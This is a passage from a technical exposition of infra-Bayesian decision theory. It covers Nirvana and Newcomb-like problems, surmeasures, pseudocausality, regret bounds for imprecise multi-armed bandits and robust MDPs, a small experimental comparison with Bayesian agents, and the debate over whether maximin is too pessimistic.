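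*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* gives a simpler definition, which compares policies only with the best one. Roughly, a problem fails if some inferior policy differs from the best policy only in situations that never arise under the inferior one. A theorem states that if a problem passes, the optimal loss in the infra-Bayesian model converges to the true optimal loss. Policies that become optimal in the model as the agent grows more patient also become optimal for the problem itself.

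### How much a small error rate helps

If the predictor errs 1 per cent of the time, the agent sees both a full and an empty box B with positive probability, whatever the prediction. Any false prediction now carries some chance of unlimited reward, so it can't be the worst case. The UDT policy guarantees 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1 = $99.01, while always taking both boxes guarantees 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 101 = $2. Any error rate above zero rules out false predictions as the worst case in the same way.

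A limited reward is less effective. If Nirvana is worth only $101, the highest ordinary payoff, then a UDT agent that the predictor expects to take both boxes gets 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 101 = $2, and the tie returns. For the false prediction to be no worse than the true one, Nirvana must be worth at least $9,802.

Repetition can make up for this when the predictor is fallible. In the model with missing probability, a contradiction removes the whole history in which it occurs, including the losses before it. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* considers a predictor who sometimes fills box B for an agent that would take both. With the larger sums and an error rate of 1 per cent, the worst-case loss in a single round is about 0.989 for both the UDT policy and the policy of always taking both boxes. Always taking both keeps the average loss at that level however long the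 game lasts. The UDT policy's average falls to 0.979 over two rounds and 0.37 over a hundred, and approaches 0.001, its loss when the predictor is right. It falls because a worst-case environment can't keep mispredicting this agent without almost certainly producing a contradiction.

In later work on the theory's foundations, Appel states the general trade-off between the chance of exposing a false prediction and the value of Nirvana. Allowing false predictions leaves the value of every policy unchanged if two conditions hold. First, the chance of exposing a false prediction is at least some fraction x of the change that the prediction makes to the probabilities of what happens. Second, the agent's ordinary utilities never exceed x when Nirvana is worth 1. In Appel's example of a violation, the god Anubis judges an agent after death by what it would do in some very unlikely situation in the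 afterlife. A misjudged agent is devoured, and its tiny chance of proving Anubis wrong does not make up for this unless Nirvana is worth vastly more than anything else.

### Three ways to repair the translation

The first repair makes the agent explore. The agent forms an intention, and then a random device occasionally makes it do the opposite. The predictor foresees when this will happen and, in those cases, reverses her decision about filling the box. The agent goes to Nirvana if its intention on seeing the box differs from the one she predicted.

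Suppose she has wrongly fixed on "intends to take both, whatever it sees". On a round of exploration she expects this agent to do the opposite and take B alone, so she fills the box. The agent sees a full box and intends to take B alone. The device makes it reach for both, but the mismatch between its intention and her prediction has already been revealed. If the device intervenes 1 per cent of the time, the UDT policy guarantees $99 and always intending to take both guarantees $1.99. The agent chooses correctly, though it occasionally does something it didn't intend.

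The second repair keeps the predictor perfect and changes the mathematical definition of "impossible". Suppose the predictor expects a UDT agent to take both boxes. The agent's expected reward is infinite if the predictor's error rate is positive, however small, but drops to $1 if the rate is zero. To prevent this drop, Kosoy and Appel introduce surmeasures. A surmeasure is a measure that also labels each history ending in Nirvana as possible or impossible. A history can be possible even if its probability is zero, as if that probability were infinitesimal. The worst-case environment must avoid every possible route to Nirvana, including these, which again rules out the false prediction.

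Kosoy and Appel also arrive at surmeasures by redefining the distance between measures, which suggests that the labels aren't arbitrary. Under the new definition, a measure that allows a particular route to Nirvana stays at least a fixed distance from one that doesn't, however improbable the route. Adding the limits that are missing under this definition produces exactly the surmeasures.

The third repair is to use belief functions directly instead of sets of environments. The belief function then assigns each policy only the outcome that occurs when the predictor is right, so the UDT policy gets $100 and always taking both boxes gets $1. Always taking B alone also gets $100, because an agent following either $100 policy never sees an empty box.

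With surmeasures, which allow infinitesimal chances of Nirvana, Kosoy and Appel's translation between environments and belief functions works for every acausal belief function, and every policy has the same worst-case value in both forms. Exploration doesn't give an exact equivalence, because it changes the problem slightly, but the resulting loss shrinks to zero as exploration becomes rarer.

Kosoy has since leaned towards leaving such problems unrepaired. Following the best policy in a problem that isn't pseudocausal can require an agent to stick to a plan after seeing something that its own assumptions rule out. But an agent that learns must drop a hypothesis when it sees something the hypothesis rules out, and she considers an agent that doesn't do so "too updateless". Yudkowsky and Soares had tied a problem's fairness to an agent's behaviour, and Kosoy would add pseudocausality as a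 condition. One critic thought learning agents should learn to solve these problems too, but Kosoy suspected that a theorem would show this to be impossible. She later noted that pseudocausality isn't quite the right condition for a related theory of hers, infra-Bayesian physicalism, whose agents would take B alone in a repeated version of the open-box problem.

### Describing the agent from outside

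The same critic thought the Nirvana trick was a sleight of hand. If the impossible cells of a table get infinite value only to make the agent ignore them, one could just as well cross them out. In the critic's view, the theory returns whatever its user put in, and the failure with open boxes confirms this. Appel's later work bears on this objection because it derives the reward for contradicting a prediction instead of stipulating it.

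Appel distinguishes two ways of describing a world that contains an agent. From the outside, a hypothesis describes the whole history of the world, including the agent's behaviour. From the agent's side, a hypothesis takes a policy as input and returns beliefs about what will follow, as a belief function does. The obvious way to get the second description from the first is to update the first on the agent having a given policy.

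After an observation, a dynamically consistent infra-Bayesian agent values the excluded outcomes at what it would have received in them. Appel treats the agent's own choice differently, reasoning that an agent that has chosen one action no longer cares what would have happened under another. The question is then which constant value for the outcomes ruled out by the choice comes closest to ordinary conditioning.

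Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and two distributions give an event probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Under each distribution, an option is worth 0.5 if the event occurs. If excluded outcomes are worth 0, the option scores 0.1 and 0.4, so the worst case is the distribution that gives the event probability 0.2. If they are worth 1, it scores 0.9 and 0.6, so the worst case is the distribution that gives the event probability 0.8. Appel considers the second result clearly preferable. This is a change of view, since Kosoy and Appel had earlier associated the value 0 with ordinary probability theory.

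Giving the excluded outcomes a value of 1, the maximum, is the Nirvana trick. In Newcomb's problem with closed boxes, the outside description contains two histories and assigns them no probabilities. In one, the agent takes only box B and gets $1,000,000. In the other, it takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Updating on "the agent takes only box B" leaves the first history unchanged and raises the value of the second to the maximum, so the worst case is $1,000,000. Updating on "the agent takes both boxes" gives a worst case of $1,000.

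Appel's second reason for the maximum comes from logic. If two beliefs contradict each other, they have no distributions in common. By convention, the lowest value over an empty set is infinite, or 1 if utilities can't go higher, so a worst-case reasoner assigns a contradiction the highest possible value. Updating with a value of 1 amounts to treating every history that conflicts with the agent's choice as a contradiction.

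The outside view also explains why open boxes are harder. If the description records only what the agent sees and does, it includes the history "B is empty and the agent takes both". That history is compatible with the UDT policy, so updating on the policy doesn't remove it, and the worst case is $1 again. If the description also records the agent's policy, the history is labeled "always takes both", and updating on the UDT policy excludes it. An acausal hypothesis treats the policy as a fact about the world that other things can respond to, while in a pseudocausal hypothesis the agent influences the world only through actions that make bad histories inconsistent.

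### The cost of defying predictions

A side effect of the derivation is that an agent that updates this way is drawn to whatever it was expected not to do. Appel shows this with a known problem for EDT. An agent can go left for a utility of 0.4 or right for 0.5. Very rarely, a cosmic ray flips its choice and damages its later decisions, which leaves it with a utility of 0. The agent is 99.9 per cent sure that it will go left, and it believes that if it goes right, a cosmic ray will be the reason. An EDT agent therefore goes left, which fulfils its own prediction.

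Encoding the problem in different ways gives an infra-Bayesian agent different scores:

| Outside description | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| One distribution: left 99.9%, right because of a ray 0.1% | 0.4006 | 0.999 |
| Two distributions: certainly left, or certainly right because of a ray | 0.4 | 0 |
| Two distributions: intends left or intends right, with a ray flipping either 0.1% of the time | 0.4006 | 0.5005 |

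In the first row the agent goes right, but only because going right would contradict a confident prediction. By the same reasoning, an agent that was sure it would never launch nuclear weapons would have a reason to launch them. Appel's remedy is to leave the agent's choice open by making sure that, for each option, the set contains at least one distribution under which the agent is likely to choose it. In the other two rows, where this holds, the agent goes left if going right would summon the ray, and right if rays are merely rare.

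The derivation seems to remove much of the reason for calling Nirvana ad hoc. The reward no longer depends on an invented state, and the same rule explains both the success with closed boxes and the failure with open ones. But Appel chose the value 1 partly because it gives sensible results, and treating unseen observations differently from unchosen actions depends on a claim about what an agent should care about. In Newcomb's problem, the outside description must also leave out the history in which the agent takes both boxes and finds the million, so the critic is right that the user supplies the link between prediction and choice. Kosoy replied that the more central question is whether an agent can learn such links.

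## Bandits with traps and unknown payoffs: learning under worst-case beliefs

An agent that doesn't know how its rewards depend on its choices can learn this only by choosing repeatedly. The simplest model of this is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. In each round, the agent pulls one of several arms and receives a reward. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) starts from the standard version, in which every arm has a fixed reward distribution that the agent doesn't know. The agent has to spend some rounds trying out arms, and it earns less on average when it pulls a poor one.

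Regret measures this loss. After N rounds, it is N times the expected reward of the best arm, minus the agent's expected total reward. If one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, an agent that pulls them at random has a regret of 0.2 per round, or 200 after 1,000 rounds. If an agent learns, its average regret per round should shrink towards zero, so its total regret must grow more slowly than N.

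A standard algorithm, UCB ("upper confidence bound"), achieves this by adding a bonus to each arm's average reward so far and pulling the arm with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as the agent pulls an arm more often. Each pull either earns a good reward or helps the agent correct an estimate that was too optimistic. With K arms and N rounds, UCB's regret is at most roughly proportional to √(K·N·ln N), and no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √(K·N). Ignoring the logarithm, quadrupling the number of rounds only doubles UCB's bound.

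### When none of the hypotheses is true

A Bayesian agent begins with a prior over hypotheses about the arms. If the prior assigns the true hypothesis probability w, the agent's probability for any sequence of results is at least w times the true probability. Its total logarithmic score therefore falls short of the true hypothesis's score by at most ln(1/w), however long it plays. This guarantee requires w to be positive. That assumption is called realizability, and it means that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses.

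Without realizability, an agent can become more and more certain of something false. Suppose it considers only two hypotheses about an arm, that the arm pays 1 with probability 0.8 or with probability 0.2, and starts with even odds. The true probability is 0.55. Each payment multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and each failure divides them by four. After 55 payments and 45 failures, the odds are 4¹⁰ to one, or about a million to one. If a second arm then becomes available that always pays 0.6, the agent stays with the first, expecting 0.8 per round but getting 0.55 on average. Its regret grows by 0.05 per round, and further evidence only makes it more confident in the false hypothesis.

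In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue that agents in the physical world are normally in this position, because an exact description of the world would need astronomically many states and computing what the world does is far beyond any agent inside it. Work on adversarial bandits partly addresses this by letting rewards change arbitrarily from round to round and comparing the agent with the best single arm in hindsight. But this works only if there are few arms or the reward depends on the arm in some regular way.

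In Kosoy's example of a problem where neither holds, a city sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. Residents of one neighbourhood drive to the beach or to the cinema. Their total number of trips has a fixed expected value, but the split between the two depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights themselves. A slight change in timing might send everyone to the beach. No fixed distribution describes these drivers, but a credal set can fix the expected total and leave the split open.

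### Regret against a set

In Kosoy's imprecise bandits, a hypothesis H assigns a credal set H(x) to each arm x. When the agent pulls the arm, nature draws the outcome from some distribution in that set. It may choose a different distribution each time and take everything that has happened into account. If r is the reward, the regret against H after N rounds is

N · maxₓ min { E_μ[r] : μ ∈ H(x) } − (the lowest expected total reward that nature can hold the agent to while obeying H)

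The first term is what an agent that knew H could guarantee by pulling the best arm every time. This is a weaker standard than matching the best arm in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy justify it by pointing out that in some problems with many steps, regret measured in hindsight must grow exponentially with the number of steps.

In the example above, the hypothesis "the first arm pays at least half the time" is true, and the best guarantee under it is 0.6, from the second arm. An agent that always pulls the second arm has no regret against this hypothesis, even if the first arm pays 90 per cent of the time. However, several hypotheses can be true of the same environment, and an agent with low regret against every hypothesis in its class must do about as well as the best guarantee among the true ones. If the class also includes "the first arm pays at least 85 per cent of the time", the agent has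 to discover that this is true as well.

Kosoy and Appel originally defined learnability using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which measures how much the agent cares about later rewards compared with earlier ones, and total utility scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A class of hypotheses is learnable if there is a policy for each γ such that the regret of these policies against each hypothesis in the class goes to zero as γ approaches 1.

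Their Proposition 12 states that if a class is learnable at all, then an agent that follows the best policy for a prior over the class will learn it, provided that every hypothesis has positive weight. To see why, let ζᵢ be the prior weight of hypothesis i and Rᵢ(π) the regret of policy π against it. The value of a policy under the prior is the weighted average of its worst-case values under the hypotheses, so the best policy π* has the lowest weighted average regret. For any other policy π,

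Rᵢ(π*) ≤ (1/ζᵢ) · Σⱼ ζⱼ Rⱼ(π)

If π is one of the policies that learn the class, the sum goes to zero as γ approaches 1, and so does the left side. The factor 1/ζᵢ makes the bound looser for hypotheses with a low prior. If the average regret of π is 0.001, the bound on the regret of π* is 0.1 for a hypothesis with a weight of 0.01. The same argument works for ordinary Bayesian agents, whose hypotheses are single environments. Gelb's 2025 series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* presents the Bayesian theory first and then its counterpart for credal sets.

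Some classes aren't learnable because they contain traps, which are mistakes that substantially reduce the agent's payoff however patient it is. Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons, and its first press determines whether it gets 1 or 0 in every later round. If it doesn't know which button is better, then whatever it does, its regret is at least one half under one of the two possibilities. The agent can't experiment, so its choice depends on its prior. Replacing single environments with sets of environments doesn't remove this difficulty.

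### One regret bound and what it assumes

Kosoy's algorithm for imprecise bandits adapts UCB. It keeps a list of hypotheses that the evidence hasn't ruled out and selects the one with the highest guaranteed reward. This makes the agent optimistic about which hypothesis is true, while it still assumes the worst about whatever that hypothesis leaves open. The agent pulls the selected hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome is informative enough to shrink the list, discards the hypotheses that fit that average badly, and selects again.

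Her main theorem makes four assumptions:

1. Each credal set constrains only the expected value of the outcome, where an outcome may be a list of several numbers.
2. The constraints are linear equations, so a hypothesis may fix a total but not merely set a lower limit on it.
3. The reward is a convex function of the outcome and doesn't change too steeply.
4. A vector with a fixed number of dimensions describes each hypothesis, and the equations depend linearly on this vector.

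Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret after N rounds is then at most of the order of

R · S⁻¹ · D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · √N + D_Z² · C

Here D_Z is the number of dimensions needed to describe a hypothesis, D_W is the number of dimensions of the constraints, C is the range of the reward, and R measures the size of the largest hypothesis vector. S is at most 1 and is small when the constraints cut the space of outcomes at a shallow angle. The number of arms doesn't appear, so the bound also covers the traffic lights, which have infinitely many possible timings.

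The second assumption excludes some natural hypotheses, such as "this arm gives a reward at least half the time" when the agent sees only its reward. Kosoy reports that hypotheses of this kind often have poor regret bounds. This matters less when there are only a few arms, because algorithms for adversarial bandits can handle these hypotheses.

Appel and Kosoy reduce the factor D_Z² in the leading term to D_Z, which matches the best results for ordinary linear bandits. Their method separates prediction from choice. For prediction, they run an imaginary betting market in which each hypothesis is a bettor, and they set the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. If the odds kept contradicting a true hypothesis, its wealth would grow until it exceeded that total, which is impossible. The odds must therefore come to agree with every true hypothesis.

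Appel and Kosoy add another bettor, which profits whenever the market expects too much reward. This bettor is needed because a forecast can agree with the true hypotheses and still be too high. For example, if the hypothesis is that an arm pays at least 0.7 on average, and the arm actually pays 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis but too high. The agent picks a lottery over arms that either earns a good reward or helps it tell the remaining hypotheses apart. Appel and Kosoy point out that their bounds concern how much experience the agent needs, and they don't claim that it could do the calculations in a reasonable time.

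### Planning when nature moves at every step

A bandit's arms are the same in every round, whatever the agent did before. In a Markov decision process (MDP), actions also move the agent between states, and the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A robust MDP replaces the single probability distribution for each state and action with a set of distributions. Aryal and colleagues trace the idea to two 2005 papers, by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui. In the version that Appel and Kosoy study, nature chooses a distribution from the relevant set at every transition, after seeing the state and the agent's action.

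If nature can choose freely each time, the agent can plan backward from the last step. Let V_h(s) be the highest expected reward that it can guarantee from state s at step h, and let M(h, s, a) be the set of distributions over the next reward r and next state s′ if it takes action a. Then

V_h(s) = maxₐ min { E_μ[ r + V_{h+1}(s′) ] : μ ∈ M(h, s, a) }

This works for the same reason that conditioning is safe with a rectangular credal set. Nature's choice at one state doesn't limit its choice at another, so the worst case for the whole plan consists of the worst cases for its separate steps. With ten steps, five states and two actions, we can calculate just 50 values of V instead of evaluating all 2⁵⁰ possible plans, or about a million billion.

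The formula gives the wrong answer if nature can choose only once. Suppose a railway switch is up with probability θ, which is between 0.2 and 0.8. A robot goes to platform A if the switch is up and to platform B if it is down. It can then take a guaranteed 0.3, or bet that the switch will be in the opposite position next time and win 1 if it is right. If θ is the same both times and the two positions are independent, a plan to bet at whichever platform it reaches wins with probability 2θ(1 − θ), which is at least 0.32, so the robot should plan to bet.

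If the robot plans step by step, it assumes the worst case on each platform, which is θ = 0.8 on A and θ = 0.2 on B. The bet is then worth 0.2 on either platform, so the robot takes the 0.3. That would be right if nature could reset θ after seeing the switch's first position, but the robot knows that θ stays the same and has to ignore this to plan step by step. Whether nature can reset θ is also the difference between Grünwald and Halpern's early and late games, and the robust MDP models the late game.

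Aryal and colleagues note that robust MDPs also usually assume an environment that doesn't respond to the agent's policy. When the environment contains a predictor, planning step by step can fail even if the agent has a single probability distribution, as in the version of Newcomb's problem with open boxes.

Appel and Kosoy's framework also covers agents that must learn a robust MDP by acting in it over many episodes. They treat each complete plan for an episode as an arm and the events of the episode as its outcome. If the numbers of states and actions are finite and the reward still to be won is bounded, they prove that regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes. The best earlier bound grew as the two-thirds power. Much other work on robust MDPs assumes that the agent trains in a simulator and that reality lies within some distance of it, so the simulator must be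 fairly accurate.

### Experiments with a small agent

In their 2026 workshop paper, Aryal and colleagues built an infra-Bayesian agent for problems with no changing state and compared it with ordinary Bayesian agents. As a check, they first gave both kinds of agent the same hypotheses and a single prior, with no worst-case uncertainty. The two kinds of agent behaved identically on four two-armed bandit problems, as the theory predicts.

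In the next experiment, the first arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism resets both probabilities before each pull, so earlier results don't help predict the next one. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the first. Aryal and colleagues gave their Bayesian agents priors that made them certain of one corner of the permitted range, such as 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 for the second. An agent with that prior pulls the first arm and may average only 0.3.

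The infra-Bayesian agent has the lower worst-case regret in this comparison, but the rival's prior seems designed to fail. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior over the permitted range would also recommend the second arm. The maximin rule does not minimize the regret they report, either. The second arm can fall short of the better arm by up to 0.3 per round, and the first by up to 0.5. An agent following minimax regret would pull the second arm with probability 5/8 and the first with probability 3/8. It would lose at most 0.1875 per round on average, but it would guarantee an average reward of only about 0.36, less than the maximin rule guarantees.

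For Newcomb's problem, they put 1 in the transparent box and either 10 or nothing in the opaque one. If the agent takes only the opaque box with probability p and the predictor's accuracy is α, she fills the box with probability

P = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

and the agent's expected reward is 10P + (1 − p). This rises with p when 10(2α − 1) exceeds 1, which means when α is above 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box above this accuracy and both boxes below it. At exactly 0.55, either choice is worth 5.5.

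However, the agent was told the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Each policy also had only one possible distribution, so there was no worst case to consider. The agent succeeded because it compared whole policies and knew how the prediction depended on them, and a UDT agent with an ordinary prior would have done the same. Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues that is more troubling for ordinary learners. Agents that learn a value for each action in such environments can settle only on ratifiable policies, under which no other action looks better, and may never settle on the best policy.

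The trap bandit is a better test of caution. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the arm that pays more often also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent gives equal prior probability to the two arrangements of the arms but, unlike the Bayesian agents, does not assign a probability to the world being risky. A greedy agent always takes the action that looks best for the current round.

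| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

Aryal and colleagues don't state how many pulls each run had or how likely a catastrophe was, but the figures fit 100 pulls and a 1 per cent chance on each pull of the trapped arm. That arm is then worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull and the other is worth 0.3, a difference of 9.6. In a typical risky world, the infra-Bayesian agent therefore pulls the trapped arm just once. Its worst case is always that the world is risky, so if the first arm it tries pays out, it concludes that the arm is probably trapped and switches to the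 other.

It does the same in a safe world, where the arm that gives a reward more often is simply better. Each pull of the worse arm loses 0.4, so a median loss of 39.6 means 99 such pulls out of 100. The Bayesian with the right prior typically pulls the worse arm only once.

The Bayesian agent that gave a risky world a prior probability of 1 per cent, when the true probability was 99 per cent, kept pulling the trapped arm until a catastrophe happened. A Bayesian agent using Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts on it, did hardly better with the same prior and had a median regret of 595.2. In the runs with a regret of 960, the agent happened to escape catastrophe and pulled the trapped arm all 100 times. This luck did not lower its regret, which is calculated from expected rewards rather than the rewards received.

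A Bayesian doesn't need an accurate prior to avoid this. If the probability of a risky world is α, the expected loss is 9.6α from pulling the trapped arm and 0.4(1 − α) from avoiding it, so a greedy Bayesian is cautious whenever α exceeds 0.04. With a prior of 50 per cent on the risky world, or even 10 per cent, it would have behaved like the infra-Bayesian agent. The experiment shows the danger of being almost sure that a world is safe, but leaves open whether an agent should decline to assign that a probability at all.

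The experiment doesn't test realizability either, because even the badly mistaken Bayesian had the truth among its hypotheses. That agent would also have recovered in a longer run. On average, it pulls the trapped arm about 100 times before the first catastrophe, with an expected loss of about 960. It then knows the world is risky and stops pulling that arm. The infra-Bayesian agent in a safe world loses 0.4 on nearly every pull, and nothing it observes on the worse arm will make it switch. After 2,400 pulls, it has also lost about 960, and its losses continue. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret remains linear, meaning that it grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

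### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

An agent that gives up most of its winnings for fear of a nonexistent trap seems too pessimistic, which is the usual complaint about maximin. Kosoy replies that infra-Bayesian agents take the worst case only within each hypothesis and have an ordinary prior over the hypotheses. For example, one hypothesis might put an upper limit on the probability of having a stroke in the next few seconds, and an agent that learns this hypothesis won't act as if a stroke is imminent. She says these agents assume the worst only about what is "not only unknown but unknowable".

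We can try this reply on the trap bandit by giving the agent prior weights on two hypotheses, "the world is safe" and "the world is safe or risky". This doesn't help a greedy agent much, because it will pull the arm with the higher payoff only if the first hypothesis has a weight above 0.96. The second hypothesis then has a weight below 0.04, the threshold at which a Bayesian becomes cautious.

A patient agent that plans ahead would do better. It can keep pulling the arm with the higher payoff and abandon it at the first catastrophe. If the world is risky, the agent loses about 960 on average by doing this, which hardly matters over a long enough future. In a risky world, the chance of 500 pulls without a catastrophe is under 1 per cent. Both hypotheses are therefore learnable, and by Proposition 12 an agent with the best policy for this prior learns them. If a single catastrophe ended the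 game for good, the agent couldn't find out whether the world was safe without risking that catastrophe, so it would have to rely on its prior.

Kosoy's reply therefore seems right about agents that are patient and have a rich enough set of hypotheses. But what counts as unknowable depends on that set. In the experiment with changing probabilities, the infra-Bayesian agent would keep pulling the second arm even if the first had paid out more often for 10,000 rounds. Aryal and colleagues call this correct, since an adversary might be making the first arm look attractive. An agent that also considered the hypothesis that the probabilities never change could learn to pull the first arm. Somebody has to decide whether to include that hypothesis and how much weight to give it, which is the kind of choice Knightian uncertainty was meant to avoid.

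Kosoy argues that Bayesian averaging over all hypotheses requires a worse assumption than infra-Bayesianism does. Solomonoff induction, the ideal Bayesian method, considers every computable hypothesis and favours those that a short program can generate, but no computer can carry it out. A version that a real agent could run would need the universe to be both simple and easy to compute, and she thinks it isn't. An infra-Bayesian agent needs the universe to have only some simple, easily computed properties that it can exploit.

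Another worry is that maximin can recommend against its own use. In Grünwald and Halpern's guessing problem, an agent that updates and applies maximin again has a worse guarantee than one that ignores the signal. So if the agent must decide before seeing the signal how it will choose afterwards, maximin recommends leaving the later choice to a Bayesian who thinks the signal is irrelevant. Nobody in this problem punishes agents for using maximin, though such punishment could make any decision rule recommend against itself. The infra-Bayesian update avoids this result if the agent starts with the best policy.

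Someone who still finds maximin too pessimistic might prefer the Hurwicz rule, which scores an option by a weighted average of its worst and best cases. Kosoy shows that the option the Hurwicz rule selects is also best by maximin under a modified credal set. The modified set replaces every distribution ν with the mixture tν + (1 − t)μ, where t is the weight on the worst case and μ is the distribution most favourable to the selected option.

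In the counterfactual mugging with a coin of completely unknown bias, for example, an agent that gives equal weight to the worst and best cases values paying at 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = $4,950, so it pays. Mixing the most favourable coin, which always lands heads, equally with every possible coin gives a set in which the probability of heads is at least one half. A maximin agent with that set also pays, with the same guaranteed expected value of $4,950. A disagreement about how pessimistic to be can therefore always be restated as a disagreement about which distributions to include in the set.

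Kosoy has asked which decision rules besides maximin an agent could learn to follow. The Hurwicz rule, like maximin, is learnable for a large class of finite environments in which the agent can always get back to any state. Rules under which adding possibilities never lowers the score are also learnable, but they amount to assuming that nature is on the agent's side, and she doesn't find them interesting. A rule that adds the worst case for one reward to the worst case for another is not learnable in general. She doesn't know whether any other continuous rules are learnable. If none are, maximin would gain a new kind of justification, because as far as she knows, no axiomatic foundation for decision theory has required learnability.
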